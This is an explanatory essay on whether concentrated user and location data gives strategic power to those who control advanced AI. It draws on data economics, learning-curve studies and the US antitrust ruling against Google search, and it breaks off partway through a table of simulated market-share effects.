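# Does concentrated data give strategic power to whoever controls advanced AI?

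## What would it mean for data to give strategic power?

Companies and governments keep large stores of records about what people do and where people and things are. For a long time, these records were hard to use because an analyst can read only a limited number of files a day. Advanced AI removes much of that difficulty because it can analyze messages, photographs and movement logs in bulk. Economists, competition authorities and security analysts disagree about whether holding such records now gives a company or a state power over others, and whether that power would last.

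Marty and Warin (2025) argue in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* that data and compute (the chips and data centres that train AI models) "have become the decisive strategic assets in generative AI". This claim is hard to test as stated because "data", "strategic" and "decisive" can each mean several things, and it is much more plausible on some readings than on others.

### The records and their holders

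Behavioural data means records of what people do, such as searches, clicks, purchases, messages and contacts. A well-known example is a log of web searches that the American internet company AOL released to researchers. AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the description that came with the file, lists five fields: a user number, the words typed, the time and, if the user clicked on a result, its position in the list and the site it came from. An invented line might read: user 1234567, "knee pain at night", 7 March, 21:14, third result, a hospital's website. The file holds about 36 million such lines from 657,426 people over three months.

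Geospatial data means records of where people and things are, from phones, vehicles, sensors, maps and satellites. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint*, which the US Federal Trade Commission filed against the data broker Kochava, describes a typical record: a latitude and longitude, a time, and an advertising ID that the phone's operating system assigns. A single line puts one phone at one spot at one moment. A few months of lines show where its owner sleeps, prays and sees a doctor. (Plenty of geospatial data has no person in it at all. A satellite picture of a harbour is an example.)

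The largest stores of behavioural data belong to the big online platforms. Google reports more than 5 trillion searches a year, or 158,548 a second (Search Engine Land, *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*). At that rate, Google receives as many queries in just over two minutes as the entire AOL file contains. Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion people using its apps on an average day in June 2026. Apple and Google also write the operating systems that issue the advertising IDs used in much of the trade in phone locations.

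Brokers such as Kochava collect and sell those locations, though regulators can close parts of this market. *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported a proposed settlement that would stop the company from selling data tied to sensitive places without people's consent. Satellite companies such as Planet Labs take and sell pictures of the ground. States hold administrative archives and health records, buy data from the brokers, and collect their own through intelligence services. Marty and Warin note that the leading AI laboratories have so far made little use of government data.

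### Training a model and finding a person

Training use means using data to make an AI model more capable in general. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its developers collect sensor readings and records of what expert drivers did at each moment, then fit a very large statistical model that predicts the expert's action from the readings. With a little data the car may manage emergency braking, and with more it may cope with motorways and heavy traffic. The developers can then put the fitted model in any number of cars, none of which needs the original recordings to drive.

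Operational use means using data to learn about, find or influence particular people, places or markets. It doesn't require improving a model. For example, somebody could buy Kochava-style location records and look up which phones spent the night at a domestic violence shelter.

The same record can be used to train a model or to find a person, but it is valuable for different reasons. Almost any single record is dispensable in training, because a model can learn much the same thing from another driver's left turn. Someone looking for a particular phone needs the records of that phone, or of something that travels with it. A secret police force could know where every dissident sleeps without being able to build a decent chatbot, and even the best training data in the world might not help a company find anyone. So we can infer rather little about one use from evidence about the other.

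European regulators already draw a similar line. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant digital platforms, Google must give rival search engines access to some of its search data. A July 2026 decision, described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lets recipients use the data to improve their search services, including search inside AI chatbots, but not to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or sell advertising. Improving a search engine is closer to operational use, since the gain stays in one market.

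### Why data is not much like oil

Much of the talk about data as a strategic resource goes back to the slogan "Data is the new oil." It was the title of a speech that the British mathematician Clive Humby gave to a conference of American advertisers in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. The University of Sheffield's *Clive Humby* explains that the analogy compares data to a raw material that must be refined before a business can use it. The later, geopolitical reading relies on a different property of oil, that whoever controls the wells can leave everyone else without it, and this property fits data badly.

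Oil is rival, because a litre burned by one army is no longer available to any other. Data is non-rival, meaning that many can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti contrast a kilogram of rice, which feeds only whoever eats it, with a collection of a million labelled images, which any number of firms can train on at the same time. They remark that if factories and forklifts worked like this, every car worker in the economy could use the whole industry's equipment simultaneously.

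Their simplest model shows what follows from this. Take one maker of self-driving cars, firm $i$, with $\nu$ workers and data $D_i$. Its output is

$$Y_i = D_i^{\eta}\,\nu,$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much data matters. Every unit of output generates one unit of data, and the firm can use some of its own data and some of other firms':

$$D_i = [\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}N]\,Y_i.$$

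Here $x$ is the share of its own data that the firm may use, $\tilde{x}$ is the share of other firms' data that it can get, $N$ is the number of firms, and $\alpha$ is the weight of its own data relative to everybody else's. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$Y_i = \left([\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}N]^{\eta}\,\nu\right)^{1/(1-\eta)}.$$

The exponent $1/(1-\eta)$ is greater than one because of a feedback loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. How much this loop matters depends almost entirely on $\eta$. Doubling the term in square brackets multiplies output by $2^{\eta/(1-\eta)}$, which is a factor of 2 if $\eta$ is 0.5 and only about 1.08 if $\eta$ is 0.1. The value of a private hoard also depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is low, most of the benefit comes from other firms' data, so the hoard is worth less. Data being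 non-rival doesn't determine either $\eta$ or $\alpha$, and Jones and Tonetti allow that the returns to data may have a ceiling, which their formula doesn't include.

Data is non-rival, but a firm can still keep others from using it. It can encrypt its data and monitor who copies it, which is harder with its engineers' know-how. Jones and Tonetti observe that each car company keeps its driving data to itself, although the idea of machine learning is public. They expect firms to hoard data even where sharing would benefit society, for fear of helping a competitor replace them. So a rival can lack data, but only because someone is withholding it or because the rival has not collected its own.

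When a holder does share data, supplying a copy costs very little, unlike supplying oil. Google may normally charge recipients of its search data for preparing, storing and sending it, plus a reasonable return on the capital required.

Data also has substitutes. Marty and Warin list several for training: public collections of text and captioned images, synthetic data generated by an AI model, and fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a small amount of specialised data. They add that public collections are often noisy and that models trained repeatedly on AI output can get worse. In operational use, the substitute is usually another record of the same event. Someone who cannot get a phone's location may do nearly as well with card payments or number-plate cameras. But substitution has limits. ITWeb Brainstorm's *It's the data, stupid* (2022) reports that the technology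 analyst Benedict Evans criticises the oil slogan because data is many separate collections, each specific to one application and useless for anything else. That makes a hoard of records less versatile than oil, but it also means that a rival cannot fill a gap with just any data.

Finally, records gain value when someone joins them to other records, whereas a barrel of oil is worth about the same whatever is stored beside it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported from the FTC's complaint that Kochava linked its phone locations to names, home addresses, incomes and political affiliations, and marketed the result as a "360-degree perspective". AOL sorted its search log by user, so a query about a street and a query about a rare illness could appear under the same number. Before Google shares its search data, it must break that link by removing identifiers and exact times, dropping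 queries with rare words, and leaving each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The remaining data can still help rank web pages, but it is of little use for finding anyone.

### How much power?

The weakest version of the claim is that data gives its holder a useful edge, for example by helping a retailer throw away less food or a campaign waste fewer leaflets. Hardly anyone disputes this. A stronger version is that data brings dominance in a market or in politics, so that competitors cannot dislodge a company or opponents cannot remove a government.

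The strongest form of strategic power is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) offers a stricter test, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The level required also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

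This is a very high bar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage from AI. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure would be a sweeping advantage, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" on power would cancel the deterrent as well, and only that comes close to what Bostrom means.

Historical examples of this kind of power are hard to agree on. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on a chapter of Bostrom's book, one reader proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas by a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but someone objected that the Soviet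 Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany. A big lead in one thing, even in atomic bombs, may not be enough by itself. The argument that data could be enough relies on AI that far surpasses people, which might get much more out of the same records.

### Four conditions

Data gives lasting power only if it improves results, rivals lack an equivalent, the lead endures, and the holder can act on what it learns. A shop's purchase records show why all four conditions are necessary. The British supermarket chain Tesco brought in Humby in 1995 to help build its loyalty card. According to *Data isn't the new oil* (Turner, 2023), the chairman said that Humby knew "more about my customers after three months than I know after 30 years". Suppose a supermarket learns as much from its own card.

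The records may still fail to improve results. If the manager already orders the right amount of milk, a precise forecast of milk sales won't improve the order. Extra records may also be the wrong kind. Jones and Tonetti cite research finding that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but barely improved with more products in its category.

Data can improve a company's results without giving it an advantage over its rivals. Suppose two supermarkets in a town both have loyalty cards, and most families carry both. Each shop forecasts better than before and customers get fresher food, but neither shop gains on the other. This can happen even if the shops hold different records, as long as those records support the same decisions.

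Suppose instead that the rival has no card. The first shop pulls ahead, but the rival can start a card next year, and the first shop's old records lose value as families move away and children grow up. How long the lead lasts depends on how fast the shop collects new information compared with how fast its old records go stale and the rival catches up.

The last condition, that the data's holder can act on what it learns, is the easiest to overlook. The shop may discover that half the town would buy fresh fish on Thursdays but have no cold storage or supplier. It may learn which customers would pay more for the same basket but operate in a country whose law forbids charging them more.

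Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing another. Meeting all four is still not enough to support bigger claims, such as world domination, since a grocery shop that meets them has a lasting advantage only in selling groceries.

Marty and Warin's case for the strong claim has something to say on each condition. More training data makes models predictably better, they argue, at least until diminishing returns set in. Rivals lack an equivalent because Google alone has its search logs, Meta its users' posts, and Microsoft the data of the professional network LinkedIn and the code-hosting site GitHub. The lead endures because popular products keep bringing in feedback from users. And the holders can act, because the same few companies own or rent the computing power to train on what they have. The two economists concede that the barrier is "not entirely insurmountable", and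 they cite others who think that open data and better algorithms will wear it down. (Their paper also has an odd slip: it calls DeepSeek, a real Chinese company and their main test case, "fictitious but plausible". Its figures need checking elsewhere.)

They use "decisive" to mean that most companies and countries cannot catch up at the frontier of AI. This is a claim about dominance, but a much weaker one than Bostrom's. It also covers data and compute together, so it is easy to attribute to data an advantage that comes from compute. A good test of data's own contribution is whether a competitor with plenty of chips and talent but none of the private records falls behind.

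## How much does extra data help, and how fast does it go out of date?

How far a competitor with less data falls behind depends on how much each extra record improves a prediction and how long a record stays useful. Both vary widely from task to task.

Suppose the supermarket with the loyalty card wants to know what share of its customers would buy fresh fish on a Thursday. If the true share is 20% and the shop asks a random sample of $n$ customers, its estimate will typically miss by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 4 percentage points with 100 customers, 0.4 with 10,000 and 0.04 with a million. This miss, called sampling error, shrinks because chance surpluses of buyers and non-buyers cancel out in a larger sample. But it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many customers. Long before the sample reaches a million, the gains in accuracy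 become too small to change how much fish the shop orders.

### The shape of a learning curve

An AI model that forecasts sales or spots fraud has to learn much more than one average, and its error often falls more slowly. A learning curve plots that error against the number of training records, $n$. Many such curves roughly follow

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c.$$

The term $a\,n^{-b}$ is the error that more data can remove. The constant $a$ sets its size and the exponent $b$ sets how fast it shrinks (the fish survey has $b = 0.5$). The constant $c$ is the error that remains however many records of the same kind the firm adds, because the outcome depends partly on chance or the records leave out something that matters. The formula doesn't cover the very beginning of the curve. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a model with very little data does no better than a best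 guess, and its error stays flat at first, then falls.

Ten times the data multiplies the removable error by $10^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.3, the removable error falls by about half. If $b$ is 0.1, a firm with ten times its rival's data has only about a fifth less removable error than the rival, and it would need 1,024 times the rival's data to have half as much.

Measured exponents cover this whole range and more. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students fit curves to 18 public datasets on subjects such as credit risk, marketing and house prices. The formula fitted well in 78% of 1,648 attempts, and the median exponent among the good fits was about 0.5. But the largest dataset had only 54,000 rows. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, used up to about ten million rows on eight practical tasks and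 mostly found much flatter curves, though their tasks and models also differed.

| Prediction task | Exponent $b$ | Share of removable error that ten times the data removes |
|---|---|---|
| Financial market movements | 0.34 | 54% |
| Bank fraud | 0.34 | 54% |
| Weather | 0.18 | 35% |
| Map routing | 0.18 | 34% |
| Cooking time | 0.16 | 31% |
| Flight delays | 0.10 | 20% |
| Relevance of search results | 0.04 | 9% |
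| Delivery time | 0.006 | 1% |

(The last two rows need some caution. When a curve is nearly flat, it's hard to tell slowly removable error from error that will never go away.)

A high exponent doesn't guarantee that more data will keep helping. The market forecasts and bank fraud have the highest exponents in the table, yet the forecasts largely stopped improving at around a million records. The faster the removable error shrinks, the sooner only $c$ is left.

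A large $c$ makes a lead in data worth less. Suppose a small firm has 10 percentage points of removable error and a firm with ten times the data has 5. If $c$ is 2 points, their error rates are 12% and 7%, so the large firm makes 42% fewer mistakes. If $c$ is 40 points, the rates are 50% and 45%, and the large firm makes only 10% fewer. The gap is five points in both cases, and a lender or a trader might make good money from it. But someone choosing between two apps that are wrong about half the time may not notice which is better.

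The gap also narrows as both firms grow. If each firm's data grows tenfold, the smaller firm's removable error falls to 5 points and the larger firm's to 2.5, although the larger firm still has ten times the data. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) conclude that data used for prediction cannot sustain growth by itself, because errors cannot fall below zero and some events cannot be forecast. They make an exception for data used in research and development, which produces new technology and not just better forecasts.

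Ding's results include many error floors high enough to matter. The study set a target error of 0.15 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 0. For boosted trees, which performed best on half of the datasets, the median floor on classification tasks was 0.21, so in a typical case adding more rows would never have reached the target. However, the floor depends on the method and the set of facts used, so a firm that changes either may get below it.

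### More rows, longer histories and new facts

A retailer can get more sales data by listing more products or by selling the same ones for longer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, separated these two using Amazon's own sales records. They measured how the accuracy of sales forecasts changed with the number of products, $N$, and with the number of periods each product had been on sale, $T$. Theory suggests that the relative error should shrink in line with

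$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Under this formula, going from 25 weeks of history to 100 would halve the second term, and quadrupling the number of products would halve the first. But only the longer histories helped much, which is the result Jones and Tonetti cite.

The lack of gain from more products weakens the idea that a giant retailer's catalogue gives it better forecasts, because a small shop gains a week of history every week, just as Amazon does. It doesn't settle the matter, because Amazon may already have had so many products that adding more no longer helped, while a shop with 20 products might still learn something from having 200. A giant also sells more units of each product per week, which $N$ doesn't count. And the study compares Amazon with itself, not with a competitor.

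Lengthening each person's history also helps less after a point. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) used the payment histories of 100 million people to predict their behaviour. Going from 30 days of payments to 60 clearly improved the results, but going from 60 to 120 added little, because people keep paying the same bills and buying the same things.

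Older records can substitute for newer ones. In *ChronicleRec* (2026), a video-recommendation model scored 0.558 with each user's full history, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Hiding each user's latest 1,000 actions lowered the score only to 0.550. A simpler model that used only recent actions scored 0.531, but the two models differ in design as well as data, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much the older actions help.

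Learning a new fact about each person works differently from adding people. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, models a firm that predicts something about its customers, such as how much they will spend, from what it knows about each of them. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variation in spending, $S$ the share of it that the known facts could explain at best, and $n$ the number of training records. The data then reduces the squared prediction error by

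$$V(n,S) = \frac{S\,\sigma^2}{1 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{S} - 1\right)}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.2, the firm removes 19.2% of the squared error with 100 records and 19.9% with 1,000, and it can't get past 20% however many it collects. If it instead learns something new about each customer that raises $S$ to 0.4, the same 100 records remove 39%. New facts of this kind lower the floor of the learning curve, while extra records only move the firm closer to it.

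Colla Rizzi treats a better algorithm as another way to raise $S$, since it gets more out of each record. While the firm has few records, a better algorithm makes the next one more informative, so data and algorithms are complements: each makes the other more valuable. Once it has many, the firm has already learned most of what the records can teach, and a better algorithm makes the next record less valuable. Data and algorithms have then become substitutes. In this model, the switch comes at

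$$n = 1 + \frac{1}{S}\left(\frac{2}{S} - 3\right),$$

which is 171 records if $S$ is 0.1 and 36 if $S$ is 0.2. (Real models estimate many relationships at once, so they need far more.) One of Colla Rizzi's examples is Google Translate, which relied less on specialised data after it adopted neural networks that carry knowledge from one language to another.

Colla Rizzi infers that incumbents with a lot of data can lose ground to rivals with better algorithms. In another model, of two competing platforms, the incumbent's past records always raise the quality an entrant needs to win customers. But when the incumbent has many records, improvements in prediction technology first raise that required quality and then lower it.

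There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, Colla Rizzi also works out a version with many facts per person, in which $n$ counts records per relevant fact and $S$ is the share of relevant facts that the firm observes. In that version, data and algorithms become substitutes only when $S$ is above one half and $n$ exceeds $1/(2S-1)$. A firm that sees less than half of what drives its customers' behaviour, as many firms probably do, always gets more out of extra records when its algorithm improves. Second, $S$ combines the quality of the algorithm with how much the firm knows about people. An entrant can hire engineers to write a better algorithm, but they can't recreate a rival's data about its customers, such as where they slept last night.

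### How fast records go stale

*Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly text from Reddit loses its value for training language models. The researchers trained a small model to predict the next word, using 100 megabytes of text from one date, and tested it on text from a later date. They then calculated how much text from the later date would have produced an equally good model. If 50 megabytes of the newer text would do as well as the 100 older ones, the older text has lost half its value. The time this takes is the text's half-life.

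The half-life was about 3 years for world news, 4.6 for politics, 8.2 for Reddit as a whole and more than 100 for history. In the researchers' example, "download windows" might be followed by "XP" in 2002 and "10" in 2020. The decline can be uneven. Political text from 2012 lost most of its value in 2015, as the next American presidential election approached.

After one half-life, a dataset is worth half as much data, but the model's accuracy falls by a much smaller proportion. If $b$ is 0.3, halving the effective data raises the model's removable error by 23%; if $b$ is 0.1, the error rises by only 7%. So when $b$ is small and the learning curve is flat, a rival's larger dataset isn't much of a threat, and neither is the ageing of one's own data.

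Even so, commercial models can lose accuracy quickly. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a recommendation model trained only on records from before January 2022 lost 3% of its initial accuracy within a week and 6–8% within a month, depending on the measure.

Farboodi and Veldkamp add that a large stock of knowledge depreciates faster than a small one. They describe a firm that forecasts something that drifts, such as customers' tastes. Its stock of knowledge, $\Omega$, is the precision of its forecast, meaning one divided by the expected squared error. Without new data, the share of this knowledge that it loses each period is

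$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2 + \sigma_\theta^2\,\Omega},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the present carries over into the future and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the random drift. Set $\rho$ to 1 and $\sigma_\theta^2$ to 0.1, and let a period be a year. A firm with $\Omega = 10$ loses half its knowledge in a year, which leaves 5. A firm with $\Omega = 100$ loses 91%, which leaves 9.1. It began with ten times as much knowledge and ends with less than twice as much, because knowing exactly what customers wanted last year is no help in guessing how they have changed since. Accountants, meanwhile, write off all data at about 30% a year, whether it concerns people's tastes or minute-by-minute share trading.

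A head start in collecting data matters less if data loses a fixed share of its value each year. Suppose that share is half, and an incumbent collects one unit a year. Just after each year's intake, the incumbent holds one fresh unit, last year's unit now worth a half, the one before worth a quarter, and so on. Twenty years of records are therefore worth about as much as two units of fresh data. An entrant that collects at the same rate holds 1 unit after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. By the third year it has about 87.5% of the incumbent's stock and, with $b = 0.3$, only about 4% more removable error.

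More generally, if a share $d$ of the data's value survives each year, the incumbent's useful stock levels off at $1/(1-d)$ years of intake, and after $t$ years the entrant has a fraction $1-d^t$ of that stock. The half-lives that Valavi and colleagues measured are longer than the one in the invented example, so the entrant would take longer to catch up.

| Half-life of the data | Incumbent's useful stock, in years of intake | Entrant's share of that stock after three years |
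|---|---|---|
| 1 year (invented example) | 2.0 | 87.5% |
| 3.0 years (world news) | 4.8 | 50% |
| 4.6 years (politics) | 7.1 | 36% |
| 8.2 years (all of Reddit) | 12.4 | 22% |

It is a big assumption that the entrant collects data as fast as the incumbent. If the incumbent has ten times as many users, the entrant's stock of data settles at a tenth of the incumbent's, however fast old records lose their value. Valavi and colleagues similarly conclude that where data loses value quickly, a firm's advantage comes from its current users rather than its archive.

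Adding old data to an archive can even worsen a model's predictions. On weather, flight delays and cooking times, Rubachev and colleagues found that beyond roughly a million records, more old data could improve predictions for the old period but worsen them for a later one. This happened when they used old data to choose the model's settings and decide when to stop training. When they used more recent data for those choices, results for the later period generally held steady or improved. A modest amount of fresh data may therefore determine whether a large archive is useful. *Memento* (2026), on advertising at Meta, also supports this. The company's models train on a moving window of recent records and gradually forget older patterns. Training them again on the old examples most relevant to current conditions improved predictions more than replaying old examples at random.

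### Where size keeps paying

Extra data helps most clearly when the events to be predicted are rare. Suppose one bank payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. A bank with a million payments has only 100 frauds to learn from, while a bank with 100 million has 10,000. Both have more honest payments than they need. This may be why extra data improved fraud detection so much in Rubachev and colleagues' work. Fraud made up only about 0.5% of their test cases, even after they had discarded many of the ordinary days.

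Something similar happens when a task consists of many narrow categories that a model has to learn separately. In one of the two extremes that *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares, all $K$ categories are equally common, and the share a model has not yet mastered after $D$ records is $e^{-D/K}$. With 1,000 categories, that share is 37% after 1,000 records and 0.7% after 5,000, so a large lead in data soon gives almost no advantage.

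Now suppose that a few situations are common and most are rare, with the $k$-th most common one occurring in proportion to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$. After $D$ records, the model has mostly met the situations that occur more often than once in $D$, which are roughly the first $D^{1/(1+\beta)}$ of them. The rest still account for a share of cases proportional to $D^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$. This is a learning curve with $b = \beta/(1+\beta)$. A longer tail of rare situations means a smaller $\beta$ and a flatter curve, but also one that goes on falling for longer. (Researchers explain the scaling of large language models in much the same way.)

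So a low exponent also has an advantage for the firm with the most data. Each tenfold increase in data brings only a small gain, but the gains continue. Their value depends on how serious errors in rare cases are. A shop can tolerate poor forecasts for products that hardly anyone buys, but a self-driving car that fails only in rare situations still crashes. Errors on rare search queries are somewhere between these in seriousness.

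Joining datasets helps because it adds facts about each person. Colla Rizzi's many-fact formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose a firm has two files, each covering a different 40% of the facts that matter, with one training record per relevant fact. If the files describe different people, training on them separately removes about 23% of the squared error per file, or 45% in total. If they describe the same people and the firm can match them, it removes 55%. With ten records per fact, matching raises the total only from 75% to 78%. Matching files therefore improves predictions most for a holder with few records to learn from, such as a hospital studying an uncommon disease.

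## Did user data entrench Google in web search?

Web search is the best-documented case of a company accused of using its data to stay dominant. Google has about 90% of the world market. An American court has heard years of evidence on how it kept that share, and economists have run experiments on what its rivals could do with more data. Search also involves many different rare queries, and extra data tends to keep helping with tasks like this, though only a little at a time.

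### How clicks improve a ranking

Suppose somebody types "knee pain at night". The search engine searches its index, a stored catalogue of web pages, for pages that seem relevant. It ranks them using clues such as the words on each page and the links pointing to it. If most people then skip the first two results and click on the third, the engine can move that page to the top. Five hundred such clicks are stronger evidence for the change than five, which could easily be chance.

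Evidence in the American case described several Google systems that learn this way. Navboost records which results people clicked for each query over the previous 13 months. Glue does something similar for everything else on the results page, such as maps and videos. RankEmbed is a neural network that turns queries and pages into lists of numbers, placing those with similar meanings close together. Google trains it on search logs and human raters' scores. Past clicks don't help with a query that nobody has typed before, but a system like RankEmbed can treat "knee hurts when I lie down" much like "knee pain at night".

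Clicks alone can also connect queries. In 2017, He, Kannan and colleagues, in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, grouped queries whose users had clicked on the same pages, on the assumption that those users wanted the same thing. A set of 1.1 billion rare queries turned out to contain only about a tenth as many distinct requests. More clicks create more of these connections, so a large log helps even with wordings that the engine has hardly ever seen. (Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing, Google's main rival.)

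### What the court found

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

The case was mainly about contracts that made Google the default search engine, which is the one a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers about $26 billion a year for this, and Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. The contracts covered about half of all US searches.

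They also brought in a great deal of data. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. Bing couldn't have caught up by collecting data for 17 years, because many of the pages its users clicked on early would have changed or disappeared by then.

The judge called scale "the essential raw material" of a search engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes the judge's account of how Google's lead sustained itself:

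1. More user data improves the results.
2. Better results attract more users and earn more from each search.
3. More users attract more advertisers.
4. More advertisers bring in more revenue.
5. More revenue pays for more default deals, which bring in more users and more data.

Data matters at the start of this loop, and the later steps depend on users, advertisers and money. Even if a rival received all of Google's click data, it would still have to outbid Google to become the default search engine on the iPhone.

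The ruling doesn't measure how much the data mattered. Judge Mehta found that the agreements "significantly contributed" to Google's monopoly but were not the only reason for it. He declined to work out how much of Google's scale came from the agreements, since antitrust law didn't require that. So the ruling is good evidence that Google's contracts kept data from its rivals, but much weaker evidence about how well those rivals would have done with that data.

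Bing is the default search engine in Microsoft's Edge browser and gets 80% of the searches there. Mehta found that this extra volume had helped Bing nearly match the quality of Google's results on Windows desktops, which supports the claim that data improves search. But Google still gets 80% of all searches on Windows PCs, so nearly matching its quality hasn't brought Bing nearly as many users.

### Giving a search engine more data

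Search engines do better on popular queries than on rare ones, but this could be because popular queries are easier. Many people search for "facebook", for example, and they all want the same page. To avoid comparing easy queries with hard ones, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 queries that were new to one of two large search engines and later became moderately popular. Over a query's first 1,000 clicks, the share of searches that led to a click rose from about 67% to 69% on one engine and from about 71% to 73% on the other. About 98% of the clicks they checked went to pages that the engine already had, so the gain seems to have come from ranking those pages better.

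Two percentage points is far less than the gap of around 20 points between rare and popular queries, most of which is probably due to some queries being easier than others. But the researchers warn against dismissing the two points. If a newcomer could reach 60% straight away and the leaders are at about 70%, two or three points would be 20–30% of the difference.

He and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would hold the difficulty of a query fixed and vary only the data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) report such an experiment in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, using queries from German users in April 2020. Cliqz ran the same queries through the same index and algorithm with different amounts of data on past searches. The researchers also collected Google's and Bing's results for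 these queries and had outside assessors rate the results without knowing which engine produced them.

More data made Cliqz's results substantially better on rare queries but hardly changed them on popular ones, where Cliqz was already about as good as Google. Google's quality was slightly lower on rare queries than on popular ones, while Cliqz's was much lower. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the sample, so a search engine that handled only popular queries well would disappoint people most of the time.

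The 74% figure depends on where one draws the line between rare and popular queries. He et al. say that popular queries account for most searches. And a query that is rare in the records of a small company like Cliqz may be common at Google.

The experiment may understate the value of data, because Cliqz could also have used the extra records to retrain its algorithm. On the other hand, it took place before search engines had built in large language models, which can often make sense of an unusual wording without any record of what people clicked. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large search engines share data is necessary for more competition, but probably not sufficient. I​t is hard to get "necessary" from this experiment, which shows that data helps with rare queries but not that nothing else would. (The German Ministry of Finance funded the work.)

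*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment in China with a smaller technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company mixed its own suggestions with some from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the search engine's suggestions from randomly chosen users in a group of more than 2.3 million.

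Without them, people clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The effect on the search results was smaller. The researchers estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions leads to a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top result, so the 4.6% fall implies a drop of a little under 1%.

The loss also shrank over time, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to around 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think this is because the company was collecting more of its own data, which relying on the leader had slowed. But the company's suggestions already had about 100 million monthly users, and a real start-up might take much longer to recover. The company also lost a finished product of the leader's data and algorithms, so the 4.6% isn't the value of raw data alone.

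### Why people stay with Google

Better results win users only if people notice them and are willing to switch. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. They recorded searches with a browser extension and randomly assigned each participant to a control group or one of three treatments.

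One group had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Bing. So most people stay with Google because they think they prefer it, not because changing a setting is too much trouble.

Many Google users turned out to have underestimated Bing, or at least not to be very attached to Google. In another group, most participants were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. When those who had switched chose again without payment, 33% stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. An offer of just $1 brought Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, but $25 brought it to only 74%, so some people strongly prefer Google.

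The researchers offered the remaining group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After two months, 46% of those people were still using Bing. Some had come to like it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users pay no attention to which search engine they use.

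A default therefore protects Google even if its results are no better than its rivals'. It keeps users who aren't paying attention, and it prevents others from finding out that they would be happy with another search engine.

The researchers also deliberately made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to use it. For this group, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary search results, putting the best match last. These people rated Bing's results lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

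Finally, the researchers used Bing's internal records to estimate how its results on new queries improve as it collects more data. They predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. (The rates in He and colleagues' study are much higher, but the two studies use different measures and samples.) If Google has about 16 times as much data as Bing, as the court's figures suggest, each doubling of Bing's data would add only about a third of a percentage point on average.

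They then fed all this into a model of the American desktop market, in which people choose between Google and Bing.

| Simulated change | Effect on Bing's market share |
|---|---|
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality | Rises from 11% to 24% |
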